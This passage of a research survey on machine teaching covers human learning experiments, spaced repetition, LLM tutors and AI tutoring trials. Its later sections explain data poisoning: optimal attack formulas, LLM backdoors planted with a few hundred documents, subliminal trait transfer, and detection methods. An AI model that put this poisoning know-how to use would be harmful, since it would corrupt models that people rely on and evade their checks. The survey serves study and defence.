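| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Evenly spread examples | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7 | 21.6 |
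| Random sample | 33.2 | 26.2 |

Patil and colleagues gave each of 600 people one of the four lessons and then tested them on 60 lines. The far clumps and the evenly spread examples worked better than random examples, and the near clumps worked worst, even though 97 percent of participants could tell the two lines in those clumps apart side by side. A teacher who assumed learners had unlimited memory could have chosen the near clumps as optimal.

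The results favour the limited-memory model, but they don't show that its best lesson is the best one for people. The far clumps did no better than the evenly spread examples, which are also optimal for unlimited memory. The comparison with random examples is also confounded, because the random lessons had contradictory labels and the computed ones did not. Consistent labels can't explain all the results, since the near clumps had them too, but testing a random lesson with consistent labels would have shown how much they matter.

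### Teaching crowd workers

Photographs can't be ordered on an obvious scale like length, and a teacher may not know which rules people are considering. Singla and colleagues modeled a crowd worker as someone who switches rules after a mistake. Before they could compute a lesson, they had to find a scale for the photographs and the rules workers might be considering.

Sixty workers labeled 160 photographs for a task about telling butterflies from moths. A program used their answers to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map and draw a line for each worker, with the photographs that the worker called butterflies mostly on one side. A sample of 15 of these lines served as the hypotheses that other workers might hold, and the line that best separated the real butterflies from the moths was the target. The teacher needs the map only to choose the lesson, so workers can later label photographs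 that aren't on it.

They used different methods for the other two tasks. In the task about an endangered woodpecker, they listed 13 features, such as the colour of the crown, and considered rules that used one or two of them. The third task used drawings of invented insects, whose features they controlled.

About 1,600 workers took part. In all three tasks, workers who received the computed lesson classified new images better than workers who received none. A fairer test compares the computed lesson with others of the same length. It did better than a lesson from a set cover teacher, which treats people as consistent learners, though the evidence was stronger on woodpeckers (p = 0.002) than on insects (p = 0.05). The evidence that it did better than random examples was weaker overall, with p = 0.07 on woodpeckers and p = 0.05 on insects. For butterflies, Singla and colleagues report that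 it did better than both but give no significance test.

The set cover teacher started with difficult images, as one would when teaching a perfect learner. The other teacher started with easy images and moved on to harder ones, although nobody had programmed it to follow a curriculum.

### Choosing when to review

Those experiments tested people immediately after the lesson. Someone learning vocabulary wants to remember it for months, so the teacher also has to decide when to repeat each word. Repeating material at intervals is called *spaced repetition*, and most flashcard programs schedule it with rules of thumb.

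Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, treat it as a control problem, like steering a vehicle with as little fuel as possible. In their main model, the probability of recalling an item falls exponentially after each review:

m = e^(−nt),

where t is the time since the last review and n is the forgetting rate. A correct answer multiplies n by 1 − α, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 + β. The program estimates these numbers from learners' past answers.

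The teacher controls the review rate u, the chance per day that the item comes up. It tries to minimise the expected total, over time, of

½(1 − m)² + ½qu².

The first term penalises forgetting and the second penalises frequent reviews, with q setting the balance. Tabibian and colleagues work backwards from the end of the study period, asking at each moment how much a review now would reduce later costs. They arrive at a very simple rule:

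u = (1 − m)/√q.

Suppose q = 4 and the learner forgets a new word at a rate of 0.1 per day. Right after a review, m is 1 and the review rate is zero. After seven days, m has fallen to about 50 percent and the review rate has risen to 0.25 per day. If the learner then answers correctly and α is 0.5, the forgetting rate halves, and m takes 14 days to fall to about 50 percent again. The gaps between reviews therefore grow as the learner gets to know the word.

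The derivation also relies on a penalty for the learner's state at the end of the period. Without it, the rule doesn't always minimise the cost, because it depends on how well the learner remembers an item now but not on how long a review will help. Suppose a learner forgets a word within seconds of every review. Then m is almost always 0, and the learner reviews the word at the rule's maximum rate of 1/√q. This costs ½ + ½ = 1 per day, whereas never reviewing the word would cost ½ per day.

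Tabibian and colleagues tested the rule on two weeks of data from Duolingo, a language-learning app, covering about 12 million study sessions. Nobody had used the rule to schedule these sessions, but learners often ignored the app's suggested times, so some happened to review a word at roughly the times the rule would have chosen. These learners forgot more slowly than those whose timing was closer to a constant rate of review, or to a schedule that waits until recall falls to a set level. Individual learners also tended to remember words better when their timing was closer to the rule's. The comparison was not randomised, and people may keep to better schedules for the words or weeks in which they are more motivated.

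Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021) later ran a randomised trial in an app for the German driving theory test, described in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more*. They let about 50,700 learners decide when to study and varied only which questions each learner saw. One group first saw the new questions, starting with the easiest, and then reviewed the ones they were most likely to have forgotten. A second group repeatedly went through the questions from easy to hard, and a third got them at random.

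For the same number and timing of reviews, the algorithm's group typically had a forgetting rate 48 percent lower than the random group's and 40 percent lower than the fixed-cycle group's. Since the time to forget is the inverse of the rate, the algorithm's group remembered the answers about 92 percent longer than the random group and 67 percent longer than the fixed-cycle group. The paper's headline figure is 69 percent.

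These figures come from only 11,481 of the learners. Upadhyay and colleagues left out 32,445 people who used the app for less than two days, reasoning that no algorithm can help someone who is cramming, and 6,774 who had switched groups by reinstalling the app. This could bias the result, because people in the algorithm's group were more likely to quit in the first two days. About 15 percent of that group remained in the analysis, compared with 22 percent of the fixed-cycle group and 17 percent of the random group. If the people who quit tended to have worse memories, the true effect would be smaller than 69 percent. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the Duolingo data.

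### Language models as teachers

A language model can teach without being given an explicit model of the student. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still teach as if they had one, using a task that psychologists had already given to people.

A learner moves down a network of nodes and collects a reward at each, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and one route the learner took, and can reveal a single link. In an example from the instructions, the learner passes through nodes worth 2, 1 and 1. The second node also links to one worth 3, and revealing that link raises the total from 4 to 6.

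The route is evidence of what the learner knows, since a learner who knew about the link to the 3 would have taken it. A *Bayes-optimal* teacher calculates how likely the learner is to know each link, then reveals the one that should raise the learner's total the most. A teacher who puts in less effort could reveal the link between the two most valuable points, whether or not the learner already knows it.

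The Bayes-optimal teacher best explained the choices of most models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People were more divided, and many used shortcuts. In a second experiment, Harootonian and colleagues had some models do an exercise that had made people better teachers: before choosing which link to reveal, they listed three that the learner probably didn't know. The models picked sensible links, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

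The learner in this task was a simulation that always took the best route it knew. It would be harder to infer what a human student knows if the student sometimes overlooks a known route. Harootonian and colleagues also caution that a model could make the same choices as a Bayes-optimal teacher by using a learned shortcut, without inferring what the learner knows.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested longer lessons, also with a simulated student, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. The test questions came from China's university entrance exam. The teacher knew which topics the questions covered but not the questions themselves. After the lesson, the student answered the questions with the whole conversation still in its prompt.

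In mathematics, the student model scored 60.5 percent without help, 64.9 percent when its prompt only listed the topics, and 68.2 percent with lessons from the best teacher. With another copy of the student model as the teacher, it scored 66.5 percent, so most of the gain over no help did not require a more capable teacher.

Giving the teachers example problems made their lessons less effective. The student's gain from GPT-5's teaching fell from 7.1 to 4.1 percentage points, and the gains from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus fell even more. With examples, all three teachers helped the student slightly less than the bare list of topics did. In the conversations that Li and colleagues examined, teachers with examples tended to correct the student's mistakes on those problems and neglect the general idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written or found the three examples for each topic beforehand, so the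 experiment tests how teachers use examples but not whether they can choose good ones.

It is also unclear whether people would respond the same way. In chemistry, the list of topics alone lowered the student model's score from 72.2 to 67.0 percent. Reading a list of topics would be unlikely to make a person worse at chemistry, so some of these effects probably come from how a small language model handles a longer prompt.

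Simulated students can also train a teacher. In *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters taught mathematics to students simulated by a smaller model. Most of the students had a hidden preference for one kind of help, such as a comparison of two approaches or an explanation of why a step is valid. A filter blocked any message that gave away the answer or didn't suit the student, who then complained. The teacher's reward was the improvement in the student's accuracy, so it had to work out from the complaints what each student wanted.

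Students averaged 48.6 percent after lessons from the untrained teacher and 69.0 percent after lessons from the trained one. Both averages cover seven types of student, three of which were not used in the teacher's training. Part of this gain is built in, because the filter makes unsuitable help useless. But students without a preference also scored higher with a teacher trained on varied students (76.2 percent) than with one trained only on students like them (63.1 percent).

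Xu and colleagues asked 96 high school teachers to compare single replies from the two versions of the model, and the teachers preferred the trained version's reply in 79.6 percent of the judgments that weren't ties. This shows that the replies look like good teaching to professionals. No human students took part in this experiment either, so it doesn't show whether people learn more from the replies.

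### How accurate does the student model have to be?

The main objection to this approach is that a lesson can only be as good as the model of the student used to design it, as the near clumps showed.

Language models are a doubtful substitute for students because they make different mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated replies with what real middle school students had written to their mathematics tutors. When a student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one only 2 percent of the time. Small models fine-tuned on real conversations did better, but the best made the same mistake only 8 percent of the time. This is a strict test, since two real students often make different mistakes too. Still, the results suggest that a teacher trained on simulated students will get little practice with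 the errors real students make.

Even an accurate model of the average student may not fit individual students. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning Depends on One's Learning Strategy* (2025) compares two ways of ordering examples, mixing the categories or showing one category at a time. Mixing tended to work better for people who memorised the examples, while showing one category at a time tended to work better for people who looked for a rule. Telling people which strategy to use did not fully solve the problem, because some used the other one anyway.

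A rough model can still be good enough. Singla and colleagues simulated workers who differed in how strongly a contradiction counted against a hypothesis. A teacher whose estimate of this was off by a factor of two or more did about as well as one given the true value, and much better than the set cover teacher. The driving app's forgetting curve is also crude, since it treats every question as unrelated to the others. But the app updates its estimates after each answer, so it can correct some of its errors, which a fixed lesson like the clumps of lines can't do.

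### Trials of AI tutors

Trials with real students avoid the problem of simulation, but they usually test a whole product. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British secondary school students who revised science with an AI tutoring platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students who revised in their usual way. Of the 929 students who started, 31 percent missed the final test, and more of them were in the control group. Even if everyone had taken it, the trial couldn't have shown whether the choice of questions made any difference, because the two groups' revision differed in many other ways.

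One trial isolates the effect of how problems are chosen. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

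The algorithm describes a student by three numbers: a starting level, a maximum level and a learning speed. It keeps many guesses about these numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the record of the student's work, which includes how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. It then simulates many sequences of problems, picks the one that should lead to the highest level, and gives the student its first problem. After each problem it updates its guesses and plans again.

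On a written exam without AI, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the real benefit could be very small. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and near zero among students who already knew some Python. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers, who may be more willing to practise than most.

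Whether personalisation caused the improvement is less certain. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group's problems were harder on average. Chung and colleagues argue that the extra difficulty can't explain the result, because harder problems did not clearly help in their pilot study. But that analysis included only 28 students, too few to rule out a useful effect. A third group given equally hard problems in a fixed order would have separated the effect of difficulty from that of personalisation.

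## Training data and trust: poisoning, debugging, explanation and testing

The teachers so far have wanted the learner to do well. Data poisoning, introduced at the start, is the same problem with a harmful target. Zhu and colleagues write the attack as

minimise ‖D₀ − D‖ₚ subject to Ψ(A(D)),

where D₀ is the original training set, D is the altered one and A is the learning algorithm. Ψ is a condition the attacker wants the trained model to meet, such as letting a certain email through a spam filter. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, which the attacker keeps small to avoid notice. In the terms of the general teaching problem, the size of the change is the teaching cost.

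An attack at test time leaves the model alone and changes the input instead:

minimise ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ subject to θ̂(x) ≠ ỹ,

where x̃ is the original input, x is the altered one and ỹ is the correct label.

Suppose a spam filter scores every email and puts its threshold midway between the highest-scoring legitimate email in its training data, at 0.4, and the lowest-scoring spam, at 0.6. A spammer whose message scores 0.55 can rewrite it to score just under 0.5. To get the original message through by poisoning the training data instead, the spammer would have to raise the legitimate email's score from 0.4 to just over 0.5, which moves the threshold just past 0.55. This change is twice as large, but it also lets through every later message that scores up to 0.55. Poisoning is also harder to plan, because the attacker must predict how the learner will respond to the altered data.

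Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, computed such attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. One of their datasets recorded how long Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stays frozen each winter, and the imagined attacker wanted to hide the trend towards shorter freezes.

The best attack depends on how the attacker measures change. Suppose the lake froze for 104, 102, 100, 98 and 96 days in five successive winters, a fall of two days per year. If the attacker particularly wants to avoid large changes to single years, and so minimises the sum of squared changes, the best attack sets all five figures to 100, and no figure moves by more than four days. If only the total number of altered days matters, the best attack changes the last figure from 96 to 106 and leaves the rest alone. Both attacks make the fitted line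 flat.

### Backdoors in language models

Much recent research concerns *backdoors*, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text to plant a backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed was about the same for every model size tested. For the October 2025 study, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 were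 not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1 percent, which would have meant about 155,000 documents.

One likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the poisoned examples teach. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison by clean data. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

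A backdoor can require more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested one that affects how a model with 4 billion parameters uses software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with different backdoors in models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The backdoors survived further training on clean data and were stronger in the larger models. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal them.

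*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for a planted preference between two named entities. Instruction tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 percent in one with 1.3 billion. The difference may be because a preference affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes, whereas a backdoor appears only with a trigger that clean data doesn't contain. But the two experiments also used different models and training data, and neither tested models close to the size of the leading ones.

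The poisoned share does matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to εᵃ. The usual smooth models of learning predict a = 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

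### Subliminal learning

Reading training examples may not reveal that they are poisoned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. In the standard experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model is instructed to love cats and continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

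They also proved that when a student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever it is about, moves the student towards the teacher (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*).

A model with two weights shows why. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. The question about the trait is the input (0, 1). Training changes the teacher's weights to (0, 1), which raises its answer to that question from 0 to 1. The teacher's answer to any other input (x₁, x₂) is then x₂. If a student whose weights are still zero takes a step of size η towards that answer, its weights change by ηx₂ · (x₁, x₂). This raises the student's answer to the trait question by ηx₂², which is positive whenever x₂ is not 0, so the student picks up some of the trait from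 every input that uses the second weight.

The theorem doesn't cover students whose starting parameters differ from the teacher's, and Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between such models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found more in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They detected transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but it was much weaker when the student learned from number lists. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more than every student in a control group did. Among small Pythia models, this happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When starting weights and data order both differed, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

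Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train smaller models. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer easier but isn't necessary.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists of numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in the Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo family, so the order or context of the numbers must matter more in OLMo.

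The strength of subliminal learning clearly depends on training details. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Transfer was strongest with a medium number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all of a model's parameters.

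### Why inspecting examples is not enough

Filtering by content has worked poorly even with ordinary language. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu used a teacher model that had a favourite animal to paraphrase existing text. Student models trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference, even when the text contradicted it. For dolphins, the preference rose by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and 18.1 with contradictory text.

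*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a language model as a filter for training data. The model removed only one of 1,200 examples, and the student's unsafe habit did not become less common. Results varied so much between runs that a small benefit would have been hard to see, but the filter can't have offered much protection when it removed so little.

An attacker may be able to bias a learner without writing or altering any examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, which passes on a bias by selecting from existing examples, much as a machine teacher chooses from a pool. Each example is genuine, so the bias comes only from which examples the attacker keeps.

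Testing a suspicious batch by training on it alone can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to the training data, the student answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

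Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the examples don't determine which of them predicts German. The penalty on large parameters favours the task, because it is a much bigger part of each example and so needs a smaller coefficient. But ordinary questions don't contain the task, so German doesn't appear in the answers. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, so with them the learner links German to the name instead.

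In this model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary questions mentioning the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 and a perfect match (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 76 percent. Since Clarke and colleagues picked these constants by hand, the close match with the experiment shows only that the explanation is possible.

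Clarke and colleagues also found the effect outside subliminal learning, in a small image classifier trained with deliberately mislabelled digits. But their language experiments used two small models, and one of them learned the trait without any clean data when the set of poisoned lists was large enough. The effect is compatible with the finding that extra clean data makes little difference to other backdoors, since those models may already have had enough contrast.

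### Looking for a hidden trait

A developer can trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it instead of reading the examples. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried this with gradient methods, including a form of the influence functions that CUPID uses for robot demonstrations. They ranked lists of numbers by how much each contributed to a model's preference for an animal. In one model, training on the top 30 percent of lists for dogs was enough to produce the full preference, and removing the highest-ranked lists greatly reduced it. The method worked much less well for elephants, and in another model, ranking whole lists was almost useless for most animals. The developer also has to know which behaviour to trace.

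Egan and colleagues propose a method for finding an unknown trait. They have the suspected teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. If the teacher passes on a trait, the trait should change every copy in much the same way, whereas the changes from learning each task should differ. They therefore look for a direction in parameter space in which the average change is large compared with its variance across the copies.

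Suppose the changes in the trait's direction are 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and those in the direction of a skill are 1, 1, 5 and 5. The skill has the larger average, 3 compared with 1. But dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The developer can then exaggerate this direction in the model, see how the model's behaviour changes, and remove the direction if it is harmful.

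In tests with animal preferences, the method found the preference and suppressed it with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. It assumes that the trait is about equally strong in every dataset and isn't needed for the tasks. It always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result.

Another option is to watch what the finished model does. *SilentCall* reports a detector that caught every attack in its test, with false alarms on 1.73 percent of harmless cases. If one tool call in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 170 false alarms for every real attack. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of where training data came from and testing the model that generated it. This approach doesn't require recognising a bad example, but it only helps if the records are reliable and the tests reveal the trait.

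### Repairing data with trusted items

The attacker's formula can also be used to find honest mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, assume that an expert can verify a few labels but not the whole training set. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The expert checks a small number of items, which become the trusted set.
2. A program looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make the retrained model label the trusted items correctly.
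3. The program flags the training items whose labels it changed.
4. The expert checks those items and corrects any real errors.

The second step is the poisoning problem with a different condition Ψ, which requires the model to get the trusted items right. Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the program treats the labels as numbers and searches by adjusting them gradually.

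Suppose a spam filter has nine training emails, scored 1 to 9, and gives each new email the majority label of the three closest ones. Emails 8 and 9 are labelled "spam" and the rest "legitimate", but 6 and 7 are really spam too. The expert verifies that a new email scoring 6.6 is spam. Its closest neighbours are 6, 7 and 8, so the filter wrongly classifies it as legitimate. Changing either 6 or 7 to spam fixes the prediction, so the program flags only one of the two errors.

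A second trusted spam email at 5.9 has the emails at 5, 6 and 7 as its neighbours, so the program has to change two of their labels. Changing any two would work equally well, which is why the expert has to check the suggestions.

This method evaluates labels by their effect on the trained model, so it can account for how examples work together. But it has nothing to repair if the model already gets every trusted item right. It would usually miss a backdoor, because the trusted items are unlikely to contain the trigger.

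### Defending against the best possible attack

Zhu and colleagues suggest using the theory of optimal attacks to decide which data a human analyst should check. A defender who knows what an attacker wants and how the learner works can compute the best attack and first check the data it would change.

This may fail if the attacker plans differently. In the lake example, a defender who expects one large change might check any winter whose figure is more than five days from what older records suggest. That would catch the attacker who changes 96 to 106, but not the one who changes all five figures to 100, since none of those changes exceeds four days.

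A defender can also use the smallest successful attack as a measure of safety. Flattening the line in this example takes at least ten days of changes in total, so an attacker limited to nine must fail, even with a plan the defender didn't expect. This guarantee depends on knowing the true minimum. For complicated learners, a program may find only a fairly good attack, which proves that the learner is vulnerable to attacks of that size but not that it is safe from smaller ones.

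### Explaining a model by choosing examples

Machine teaching can also help people understand a trained model. The learner is then a person, the target is the model's behaviour, and the lesson is a set of examples of that behaviour. For example, a robot can teach people to predict its routes this way. In *Bayesian teaching*, a program uses the equations for teaching-aware learners described earlier to choose the examples that would most increase a person's belief in the right account of the model.

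Suppose an image classifier calls anything on water a boat. A person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it does this and an 80 percent chance that it judges photographs as they would. The person learns nothing from seeing it call a boat at sea a boat, because both hypotheses predict that answer. Seeing it call a floating crate a boat is much more informative. If the probability of that answer is 5 percent when the classifier judges as the person would and 95 percent when it calls anything on water a boat, the person's belief in the second hypothesis rises from 20 to 83 percent.

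Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested the approach in *Mitigating Belief Projection in Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Without explanations, participants expected an image classifier to agree with their own judgments. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching made them better at predicting its answers. Whole examples helped participants predict the classifier's correct answers in unfamiliar categories. Maps of the image regions that influenced its answers helped them spot its errors in familiar categories.

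*Explainable AI for Medical Imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is a related study of X-ray images. Medical experts who saw such explanations could predict the system's diagnoses, and they were more likely to approve correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Approving correct diagnoses more often is closer to what a hospital needs, because someone who can predict a system perfectly may still trust it when it is wrong.

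*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, which chose its teaching examples by set cover, tested this kind of trust with crowd workers who answered questions with a program's help. Workers who drew the right lesson from the examples improved, but some missed it. A program that chooses explanations must therefore also allow for people who misjudge what an example implies, the kind of error that Telle and colleagues model.

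### Testing whether a robot has the right values

Chosen examples can test a learner as well as teach it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask how a person can check, with few questions, whether a robot's reward function leads to behaviour the person would want, which they compare to a driving test. A robot passes if, in every state, its policy earns at most ε less than the best policy, measured by the person's reward function.

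If the robot always acts optimally for its own reward, the tester doesn't have to observe it in every state. The tester can instead check whether the robot's reward lies in the behavioural equivalence class of the person's reward. Each inequality that defines this class can be turned into a question about which of two routes the robot prefers.

Testing a robot in the six-cell grid from the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning takes only two questions: does it prefer the detour through white cells to the short route through the grey cell, and does it prefer to spend fewer steps on white cells before reaching the goal? A robot that assigns a penalty of 1 to white and 2 to grey fails the first question, because its total penalty is 3.61 for the short route and 4.10 for the detour. A robot that assigns 1 and 100 passes even if the true penalty for grey is 5, because it behaves correctly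 in this grid. Indifference must count as failure, because a robot with no preference for fewer steps on white cells might wander among them forever.

A robot that passes the test in this grid may still behave badly on other maps. The two earlier route comparisons, which narrowed down the penalty for grey, would be a stricter test for new maps with the same colours. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify a robot's values across infinitely many environments.

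The short exam requires the tester to know the features that matter and, in the simplest version, the exact reward function. It also requires the robot to answer truthfully and plan well. If the tester can only watch the robot act in a few states, the test is a heuristic, because the robot might have memorised the right moves there and behave badly elsewhere. A robot with a backdoor could also pass the exam and still misbehave when the trigger appears, because its behaviour doesn't follow from the single reward function that the exam assumes.
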